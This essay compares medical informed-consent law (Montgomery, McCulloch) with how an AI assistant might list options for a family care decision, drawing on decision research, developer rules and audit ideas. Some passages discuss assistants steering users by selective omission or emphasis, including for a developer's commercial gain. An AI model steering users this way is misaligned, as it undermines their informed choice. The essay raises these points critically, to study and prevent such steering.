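Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger, especially around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was short of oxygen before McLellan could free him. He has cerebral palsy.

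McLellan explained that the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small. She said that if she mentioned it, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she thought was not in mothers' interests.

Two Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim, largely because other responsible doctors would also have said nothing. Lawyers call this standard the Bolam test, after a 1957 case. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court overturned those decisions and ruled that the test doesn't determine what a doctor must tell a patient about risks. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would.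 The court drew on an Australian case in which the patient was already blind in one eye and the operation carried a risk of blindness in the other.

The Supreme Court refused to set a percentage above which a risk becomes material. It looked at the chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, rather than only the tiny chance of grave injury to the baby, which the Scottish judges had looked at. Stuck shoulders are an emergency for the mother too, and doctors may have to push the baby back inside her or cut through a joint in her pelvis. A planned caesarean would have carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby.

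A doctor may still withhold information if it would seriously damage the patient's health or if the patient doesn't want to hear it, but not because the patient might make a choice the doctor disapproves of. Lady Hale, who wrote a separate opinion, thought McLellan's view looked less like a medical judgement than a belief that vaginal birth is morally better. An assistant that leaves out the fall alarm because the daughter might choose it would be making the same kind of value judgement for her.

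### Ten treatments, then four

*Montgomery* left open who decides whether an alternative is reasonable. The question came up again after the death of Neil McCulloch, 39, who had twice gone into hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, saw no clear sign of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, and he told her he was no longer in pain, so she didn't offer him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. The day after he went home, his heart stopped. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs.

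One expert witness said that doctors usually gave these drugs even to patients without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart, while the other saw no benefit in them except pain relief. The family lost in the UK Supreme Court (*McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, 2023). The judges held that the Bolam test applies to whether an alternative is reasonable. Since a responsible body of doctors shared Labinjoh's view, the drugs were not a reasonable alternative and she didn't have to mention them.

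The judges illustrated the rule with a hypothetical case. A patient's condition has ten treatments, each of which some responsible doctors consider possible. His doctor thinks only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors would support her. She needn't mention the other six, but she must tell him about all four, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too.

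The doctor can't list only her favourites or drop one of the four treatments because the patient seems uninterested, though he can ask to hear less. But she may leave out any of the other six, even if she knows respectable colleagues would offer it. In principle, two careful doctors could give the same man lists of four with no treatment in common.

### Reasonable to whom?

The court wanted its decision to be consistent with earlier cases and with what doctors' professional bodies had told it. It also reasoned that a doctor shouldn't have to present a treatment she considers wrong for the patient, and that too many options could confuse him. Finally, it said doctors need to know their duty in advance, without guessing how a judge will later weigh competing experts' evidence.

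The family's lawyers had proposed a patient-centred test. A court would decide whether an alternative was reasonable, taking into account whether a reasonable patient, or this one, would attach significance to it, and whether the doctor should have known that her profession considered it reasonable. Heywood and Miola (2025) defend this test in *Back to the future*. They accept that finding the possible treatments takes medical skill, but argue that deciding whether a patient should hear about them doesn't, and that the judges in *McCulloch* failed to distinguish the two tasks.

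Heywood and Miola also think the conflict in the doctor's role is exaggerated, because she can say that some colleagues would prescribe the drug and explain why she wouldn't. Under *McCulloch*, a patient can ask about other treatments, but they point out that he can't ask about one he has never heard of. They also cite the surgeon Abeezar Sarela's argument that a doctor may leave out a treatment for non-medical reasons, such as her hospital lacking the equipment.

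Guildhall Chambers' *Back to the drawing board for patient autonomy* (2023) agrees with the court and says the ruling clarifies *Montgomery* rather than weakening it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* suggests reading the ruling as a division of labour between the doctor, who is the expert in medicine, and the patient, who is the expert in himself.

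The critics seem right about McCulloch, since hearing one sentence about the drugs would have been no burden to him. Their test is harder to apply to the invented patient. Each of the ten treatments has support from some responsible doctors, so the last part of the test could put all six missing ones back on the list, and properly explaining the risks of ten treatments would take much longer than a sentence. But the division of labour works only if the patient hears about the options where his values would affect the choice. If a treatment is a little less effective but would let him keep working, the doctor can't know whether it is worse for him without asking him.

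Courts elsewhere have given patients a larger say. Tan notes in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* that Singapore's highest court read *Montgomery* in 2017 as requiring doctors to disclose the alternatives a patient would wish to know about, including no treatment. The patient-centred approach goes back to *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), an American case about a young man who became paralysed after back surgery. In *Matthies v Mastromonaco* (1999), a New Jersey case, a doctor prescribed bed rest for an 81-year-old woman with a broken hip without discussing surgery with her. The court held that a doctor must mention medically reasonable alternatives even if he doesn't recommend them. Doctors can still leave out treatments that aren't medically reasonable, but they can't leave out reasonable ones just because they prefer another.

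Judges in England have since applied *McCulloch* in ways that soften it a little. Leitch (2024), in *Extracting Informed Consent*, describes a dentist who damaged a patient's nerve while taking out a wisdom tooth. He hadn't told her that another dentist could remove only the crown, which carried no such risk. The court ruled that he should have mentioned this operation even though he didn't perform it himself, because both experts considered it reasonable and she could have gone elsewhere. The ruling partly answers Sarela's worry, but it doesn't help when the experts disagree, as they did about McCulloch.

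### From doctor to assistant

A doctor owes the duty personally, and her employer usually pays if she breaches it. An assistant can't pay damages or lose a licence, so a similar duty would have to fall on a company. The developer trains the model, but another business may have added instructions about what to recommend. The simplest rule would hold each company responsible for the omissions it causes. For example, a care-home chain would be responsible if it told its chatbot not to mention visiting carers.

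It is much less clear whose accepted practice would set the standard. For the daughter's question, the obvious peers are social workers and others who advise families on care. Lawyers or pension advisers could be the peers for other questions, but nobody is licensed to advise on whether to leave a boyfriend or move to Chicago. Using other AI developers as the peers would be worse, because different companies' models can share the same gaps, as they did in the restaurant study. Each developer could then defend an omission by showing that its rivals' models made it too. A judge can reject a professional opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis, but only after somebody has noticed the omission.

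The patient-centred test requires the adviser to know something about the person. Montgomery didn't have to ask about stuck shoulders by name. It was enough to say she was worried about the baby's size. Similarly, if the daughter writes that her mother hardly sees anyone, that should prompt the assistant to mention the day centre. What it "ought to know" could also include anything in its stored memory of her, but it shouldn't include guesses from her name or income, for the reasons discussed with the audits. LexisNexis' *Cardiac surgery negligence* (2025) draws a related lesson from a recent English case, that a surgeon shouldn't decide how much risk a patient is willing to take.

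A doctor should list doing nothing as an option only if it is reasonable. Lady Hale observed that a pregnant woman doesn't have that choice, because the baby has to be delivered somehow. The daughter could wait three months, which may be sensible after one stumble but reckless after four falls in a fortnight, so the assistant would have to ask about the falls before deciding whether to list waiting as an option.

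A patient who sues must also show that the omission made a difference. Montgomery succeeded partly because McLellan said that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean. *Informed Consent* (Upadhyay and Holme, 2026) describes a patient who lost because the judge found that she would have had the operation even if her doctors had warned her of long-term pain. By this standard, the daughter would have to show that she would probably have chosen the missing option and that her mother came to harm without it. Lasting unhappiness in a care home is a serious loss, but it is harder to prove than a physical injury such as nerve damage.

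This way of counting harm works better for one doctor and one patient than for an AI assistant. Suppose an assistant leaves visiting carers out of its answers to 10,000 families, and 30 per cent of them would have chosen carers. If nobody can tell which families those are, each has only a 30 per cent chance of having lost anything, so every claim fails, even though 3,000 families missed the arrangement they would have picked. Real families could offer evidence of what they would have chosen, as Montgomery did. But a developer could estimate the number affected without identifying them, by including carers in the answers to a random half of the families and comparing what the two halves chose.

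### Both tests on the daughter's list

The invented assistant also narrowed ten possibilities to four. The table lists the six that the assistant left out, with a guess at how each would fare. For the professional test, the peers are care advisers.

| Missing option | Professional test | Patient-centred test |
|---|---|---|
| Carers who visit during the day | Mention | Mention |
| Rails, a stairlift and a fall alarm | Mention, unless responsible advisers think home is no longer safe | Mention |
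| A trial stay in a care home | May leave out | Mention if she sounds unsure |
| A day centre | May leave out if the worry is falls at night | Mention if she has said her mother is lonely |
| Sharing the visits with her brother | May leave out if it doesn't know about him | Ask who else could help |
| Change nothing for three months | Depends on the falls | Depends on the falls and on what her mother wants |

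The list fails both tests because it leaves out visiting carers, and probably because it leaves out the rails and alarm too. It is hard to imagine a responsible group of social workers never raising either with a family whose mother had just started to fall. The answer also falls short on the options it does include, because a doctor has to give the drawbacks of every reasonable treatment and the answer gives none for the care home, one of its four options.

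The tests give different results when advisers disagree. Suppose some responsible advisers think a woman who has fallen four times shouldn't live alone even with an alarm, while others would let her try. Under the professional test, the assistant could side with the first group and not mention the alarm. Under the patient-centred test, it would have to mention the alarm and explain why many advisers would be against it. The second answer is better here, because the advisers disagree about how much danger a person should accept to stay in her own house, and they have no special expertise in that.

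The example of the brother shows the limits of both tests. A doctor doesn't have to disclose a risk she couldn't have known about, and the assistant doesn't know the brother exists. Still, *Montgomery* describes the doctor's advice as a dialogue, and an adviser who asked nothing about the family would fall short of that.

Another difficulty is that the mother, not the daughter, is in the patient's position. *Montgomery* protects an adult's right to decide what happens to her own body, and it is the mother who would move into the care home. An assistant that followed the duty closely would at least ask the daughter what her mother wants, but it couldn't get the mother's consent because she isn't in the conversation.

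### Where the comparison breaks down

Labinjoh had met McCulloch, reviewed scans of his heart and asked whether he was in pain. An assistant knows only what the user has told it. Its judgement that an option is unsuitable therefore deserves less trust than a doctor's, which is a reason to give it less freedom to leave options out. An assistant can also name an option it doesn't favour more easily than a doctor can, because it won't be carrying out the treatment.

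The argument about certainty is also weaker for AI assistants. *McCulloch* gives doctors a predictable rule because their profession has guidelines, journals and colleagues who can testify about normal practice. Most questions people bring to an assistant have no comparable sources, so a developer would gain little certainty by adopting the professional test. But the worry about confusing people with too much information applies at least as strongly to assistants, since they can easily produce dozens of options.

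Doctors have divided loyalties too. *Montgomery* acknowledges that managers and budgets shape what a hospital can offer. But the doctor's duty to the patient is old and well enforced, whereas an assistant's developer may earn money from the assistant's recommendations. To address this, some scholars would make technology companies fiduciaries, with a legal duty of loyalty to the people who depend on them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed such duties for online companies that hold personal data. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, argues that AI systems should put their users' interests first and make any conflicts of interest plain. Khan and Pozen object in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may be opposed to those of users. Even if the objection fails, a duty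 of loyalty would only forbid leaving out options for money. It wouldn't settle which options belong on the list, and a loyal assistant could still overlook one, such as the day centre, by mistake.

### A duty that grows with the stakes

Surgeons are rarely asked about everyday choices, but the same person can ask an AI assistant about dinner and a care home on the same evening. A duty to discuss every reasonable alternative would make the answer about dinner absurd. Doctors already have guidance on adapting the process to the decision. According to Upadhyay and Holme, the British Medical Association's 2025 guidance tells doctors to consider how severe the condition is, how quickly the patient must decide, how many options there are, and how the outcome would affect the patient's life.

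A rough calculation supports having assistants do the same. Suppose an extra option takes ten seconds to read and has a 2 per cent chance of being both the best one for the user and one she wouldn't have thought of. Including it is worthwhile if finding it would be worth more to her than 10/0.02 = 500 seconds, or about eight minutes, of her time. A better arrangement for her mother is certainly worth that much, though a slightly better dinner may not be. Even if the chance were one in a thousand, finding the option would only have to be worth just under three hours of her time.

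Upadhyay and Holme criticise the medical guidance for not ranking its factors, so two doctors may weigh them differently and present the same treatments in different ways. They also doubt that a locum GP with a five- or ten-minute appointment can follow all of it. An assistant has plenty of time, though its reader may not. Its bigger problem is recognising the stakes, because a question that looks minor, such as "What can I take for a sore chest?", may come from someone whose life is at risk.

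For medical questions, there is a good case for an assistant to go beyond what *McCulloch* requires of doctors. A patient who asks an assistant about his condition before an appointment could learn that ten treatments exist, including six his doctor won't raise. He can then ask her about one of those six by name. Heywood and Miola note that a doctor who gets such a question has to discuss the treatment, though she needn't provide it and may have excellent reasons for rejecting it. If the assistant applied the same professional test as the doctor, it might leave out the same six, and the patient wouldn't know to ask about them.

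## How should an assistant build a list of options?

An assistant can't fulfill a duty to mention reasonable alternatives if it doesn't think of them. It needs a way to find options, pick a few and describe them fairly. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, often with students using pen and paper, but none of the experiments below tests the whole sequence in an AI assistant.

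### Asking before suggesting

The assistant can start by asking the daughter what options she has already thought of, but it has reason not to stop at her first answer. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) describes a study of important personal decisions in which people identified fewer than half of their alternatives. The ones they overlooked were as good on average as the ones they named. Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask before showing any suggestions, but asking first at least shows which ideas were hers.

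The wording of the request can make a big difference. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked 295 business students to list their objectives in choosing an internship. The students listed 6.39 on average, and the researchers then asked them for more in one of several ways.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
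| Think more deeply, since people usually miss over half | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same, and add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same, and add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same, and add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |

The students rated the added objectives about as important as their first ones, so the higher targets don't seem to have produced padding. But they were listing objectives rather than options, and doing it for a course assignment. A woman worried about her mother may not put up with a target of nine. Instead of asking "Anything else?", the assistant could still tell her that most people miss about half of their options at first. This takes her a minute or two, and she should be able to skip it if she has run out of ideas.

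### From objectives to options

The assistant can then ask what the user wants to achieve. The objectives people name tend to cluster in certain categories. Bond and colleagues sorted some earlier students' objectives for choosing a business school into four categories. On average, students had named 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category and 0.58 in their worst-covered. If the categories had made no difference to which objectives students named, the averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36.

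Naming categories, such as the mother's health, her company, the daughter's work and money, may therefore help. In another experiment, 158 business students listed their objectives for choosing a school. Those who got category headings wrote down 12.7 on average, and those who got blank lines wrote down 9.2. But both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed, so the headings may have led students to be more specific without making their lists more complete.

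Showing students examples seems to have made them miss more objectives of their own. Students whose page began with four sample objectives later recognised an average of 10.8 that they had missed. Some of the increase could have arisen because students didn't count the printed samples as their own when they checked their lists. Still, the assistant should probably avoid opening with "What matters to you, for example safety or cost?"

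Asking why an objective matters also helps. Bond and colleagues distinguish objectives that people want for their own sake from those that are only a means to something else. The daughter may say that she wants someone there at night. If she fears that her mother will fall and lie on the floor until morning, the underlying objective is getting help quickly. A fall alarm could serve that objective without anyone staying overnight.

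Once the assistant knows the objectives, it can look for options that serve each one. In four of their studies, Siebert and Keeney found that people created more and better alternatives when prompted with objectives. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016) found that such prompts and experience both helped.

In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, Selart and Johansen asked 65 personnel staff at a Swedish organisation how it could save 20,000 kronor. Those given a set of objectives came up with about 12 ideas each, while the others came up with 16 to 19. The researchers, who didn't know which group had produced which ideas, rated the first group's as more innovative, 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.42.

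Higher innovation scores don't mean the ideas would have worked. The examples from the group with objectives include "Increase planning" and "Expand personnel health programmes", which might well cost money. The researchers supplied the objectives. In an earlier study by León, which Selart and Johansen describe, people who first worked out their own objectives produced more alternatives, and more varied ones. These are reasons to use the daughter's own objectives where possible and to check each option against the original problem.

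All these studies measured the options people came up with. An assistant could instead generate the options itself, one objective at a time, but the studies don't show how much that would improve its list.

### Choosing options that differ

The assistant may now have a dozen options and room for four or five. If it picks the ones that fit best, it may choose several versions of the same idea. Search engines have the same problem when the top results all repeat one another. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) proposed a remedy called *maximal marginal relevance*, which builds a list one item at a time. At each step, it adds the option with the highest value of

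*λ* × fit − (1 − *λ*) × similarity,

where similarity means how close the option is to the most similar one already on the list. The number *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, only fit counts, and lower values give more weight to variety.

Suppose that the care home fits best, with a score of 0.90, and goes on the list first. With *λ* at 0.7 and invented scores, the contest for second place looks like this:

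| Option | Fit | Similarity to the care home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial stay in a care home | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| Sheltered housing | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Visiting carers | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Sharing the visits with her brother | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.39 |

Visiting carers come second. If sharing the visits has a similarity of 0.6 to visiting carers, the score for sharing the visits then drops to 0.24, and sheltered housing takes third place. On fit alone, the top three would have been the care home, the trial stay and sheltered housing, all of which take the mother out of her house.

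Someone has to choose how much weight the formula gives to variety. With *λ* at 0.4, sharing the visits comes second and sheltered housing third, and visiting carers drop off the list. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. A trial stay is almost identical to a care home if similarity means where the mother sleeps, but it differs a lot in how easily the daughter can change her mind. The argument for variety comes from the earlier arithmetic, in which a near-copy of an option adds little, not from tests with people making personal decisions.

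### Dominated options and doing nothing

The assistant should next remove any option that another one dominates, such as Cedar Lodge, which costs more than Birch Court for the same rating. It should do this before comparing the rest, because BIT's assistant identified a decoy but still recommended the subscription that the decoy made look better.

Whether Cedar Lodge is dominated depends on the objectives, though. It isn't dominated if the mother would love its sunny lounge. If the assistant doesn't know whether she would, it can keep the option and say that the extra £150 buys the lounge but no better rating.

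At this stage, an assistant can easily omit the option of doing nothing, because it seldom scores best on any objective. The assistant can make waiting a proper option by setting a date to reconsider and naming an event that would end the wait early, such as another fall.

### When a shorter list beats a free choice

Experiments provide good evidence that a computer can help people by narrowing their choices, at least when the task has a right answer. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to choose which of 16 categories blurred pictures belonged to. An image classifier narrowed the 16 categories to a shorter list called a *prediction set*.

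To build the set, the researchers first ran the classifier on 120 pictures whose correct labels they knew. The classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the error for a picture is 1 minus the score of its correct label. To include the correct label about 90 per cent of the time, the system sorts the 120 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 109th as its cut-off. For a new picture, it keeps every label whose score is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, a label needs a score of at least 0.2, so when the classifier gives "dog" 0.55, "cat" 0.30 and "bear" 0.10, people see only "dog" and "cat".

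People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8 per cent of the time. Across the settings that performed well, people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also pick "Other" and give a label outside it. The same research group later reported that people using well-chosen sets can be more accurate than either the classifier or the same people working alone.

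The group then tried the idea on a series of choices in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). They had 1,600 people play a game of fighting a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player picked one burning square to put out. An AI system scored every burning square, and the player could pick only from those whose scores were close to the best.

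At the best setting, players did 29.65 per cent better than people playing freely and 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone, so most of the improvement came from the AI's skill at the game. The players' judgement added a little, but only when the system kept them away from poor moves. The researchers call the game a toy task and caution that the result may not hold elsewhere.

Narrowing the list also causes some errors. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count the cases in which someone would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong because of the system. Suppose people would correctly label 760 of 1,000 pictures unaided, but the system's list leaves out the right label for 15 of those. People now get those 15 wrong, even if the system helps them get others right. In the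 researchers' tests, every setting that narrowed the list caused some of this harm. When the limit on harm was 1 per cent of cases, the most accurate settings exceeded it.

An assistant can't copy this method for the daughter's decision. The picture system used known answers to set its cut-off, and the wildfire researchers found the best setting by comparing scores from thousands of games. Nobody can give an assistant the correct answers for 120 earlier families, and two families with the same options may rightly choose differently. The picture task also started with all 16 labels, but a list of care options can omit one the assistant never considered.

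The best results also came from forcing people to choose from the set. The daughter can ignore an assistant's list, and she should be able to. If she has already thought of her brother and the list omits him, she can still choose him, but a restriction like the one in these experiments would prevent that.

### Reasons on both sides

After picking the options, the assistant has to decide whether to recommend one. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which decision aids give people evidence for and against several possibilities without necessarily recommending any of them. The evidence helps people reason about each option, which they may not do if they get a recommendation first and just accept or reject it.

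Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI*. People who got evidence for and against each possible answer, instead of a recommendation, made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right. These tasks had right answers too, and reading both sides takes more effort than reading a recommendation. If the daughter asks what the assistant would choose, it can tell her and say which of her objectives decided it.

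Giving every option at least one advantage and one drawback would fix the one-sided warnings in the invented answer at the start of this report. It wouldn't guarantee balance, since the assistant could pair a serious drawback with a trivial advantage.

The assistant should also tell her what it left out and why. If it says "I left out anything over £1,200 a week", she can ask it to change that limit. A general note that the list may be incomplete is more like the plain request to review, which led only a fifth of the internship students to add anything. The assistant can't explain why it left out options it never considered, but it could name the areas it searched, such as care at home, housing and help from relatives, so that she can spot a missing one.

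### What developers tell their models

Some developers publish rules that partly cover how an assistant should list options. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions tell models not to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. They also tell models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

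Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should share relevant information by default, even when nobody has asked for it. Other considerations can outweigh this, including the legitimate business reasons of a company that builds a product on Claude. It also says Claude should not create false impressions through selective emphasis and should offer balanced perspectives where relevant.

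Under these rules, a care-home chain could probably run a Claude chatbot that discusses only its own homes. But the constitution says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. The daughter would then know to ask elsewhere about care at home. Neither document says how many options a list should contain or how different they should be. OpenAI's rule on withholding applies to deliberate omissions, so it wouldn't cover a model that leaves out visiting carers because of a skew in its training.

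Published rules don't show how models behave. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, tested assistants from several developers on behaviours such as asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. The benchmark covers older models and doesn't check whether an answer left out a good option. The audits of universities, restaurants and homes examined lists, but they didn't test whether models followed these rules.

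### Checks from outside

Rules for the model won't help much if its developer earns more when users choose a care home. British financial regulation is one precedent. Since the end of 2012, it has barred advisers from taking commission from the providers of investments they recommend to ordinary customers. Advisers must also say whether their advice is independent or restricted to certain products or providers.

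An AI company could similarly keep its advertising staff away from the instructions that govern advice, and refuse payment for including or omitting options. This would probably protect the daughter better than a label, given how little sponsorship labels changed people's choices in the book experiment. But the company would lose income that may pay for a free assistant.

Outsiders could also audit the lists. They could ask care advisers and families who have faced the decision to write a reference list. They could then send the assistant the same question 100 times and count how often each option appears. If visiting carers never appear, the assistant probably suggests them less than 3 per cent of the time. The auditors could repeat the test with different names and backgrounds in the question, as in a counterfactual audit.

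The reference list may have gaps of its own, so it should include ideas from families as well as professionals. Auditors would also have to give the assistant enough details that they can judge whether there was a good reason, such as cost, to omit an option. This is practical for common questions about care, but less so for decisions that few people will ever ask an assistant about.

### From the first question to the final list

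The daughter asks again, "Should I move my mother into a care home?" (Everything that follows is invented.) The assistant first asks how often her mother has fallen and whether she was hurt. Her mother has fallen twice in six weeks and only had bruises, so the assistant has time to ask a few more questions.

The assistant then asks what she has thought of so far. She names a care home and visiting carers. The assistant mentions that most people miss about half their options at first, and she adds her brother to the list.

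The assistant asks the daughter what matters most, and she says she wants someone there at night and needs to keep her job. When it asks why nights worry her, she says she is afraid her mother will lie on the floor until morning. It also asks what her mother wants. Her mother wants to keep her garden and has been lonely since a neighbour moved away. The daughter can spend up to £1,200 a week and has no spare bedroom.

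The assistant now looks for options under each objective. Getting help quickly suggests a fall alarm, sheltered housing or a care home, and company suggests a day centre or visits from her brother. Preventing falls suggests rails, and also something missing from the ten possibilities considered until now, which is asking a doctor why her mother is falling. The assistant combines options that work well together and gives this answer:

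1. Visiting carers, with rails and a fall alarm. She could stay at home and call for help, but nobody would be there at night.
2. Visits shared with your brother, plus a day centre. She would have more company, but this depends on him and she would still be alone at night.
3. Sheltered housing. She would have her own flat and a warden, but would lose her garden and might have to wait for a place.
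4. A care home, starting with a trial stay. Staff would be there day and night, but she would have less control over her day.
5. No change for four weeks, or until another fall. You would have time to talk it over with her, but she could be hurt in the meantime.

Below the list, the assistant suggests seeing the doctor whichever option she prefers. It says it left out a live-in carer because of the cost, and moving in with her because she has no spare room.

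This answer still contains value judgements:

| What the assistant did | The judgement behind it |
|---|---|
| Asked about the falls first | Urgent danger comes before a full discussion |
| Asked what the mother wants | Her wishes count, although her daughter is the user |
| Dropped the live-in carer | The £1,200 limit is firm |
| Joined the trial stay to the care home | The difference between them doesn't deserve a separate place |
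| Included four weeks of no change | The risk of another fall is low enough to consider waiting |
| Gave each option one advantage and one drawback | Equal space is fair, even if some drawbacks are more serious |
| Put the options that keep her at home first | Less disruption is the natural starting point |

The daughter can easily correct some of these. She knows about the £1,200 limit and can raise it. She is less likely to question the order, because nothing in the answer explains it.

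The order of the options may not affect her choice much. Koralus argues that presenting many choices in different but equivalent ways gives roughly the same results on average, and that large framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest. A developer could test this by shuffling the list for different users. If the order does matter, the assistant could ask her whether to start with the safest arrangement or the least disruptive one, though by then she would have answered half a dozen questions and might just want the list.
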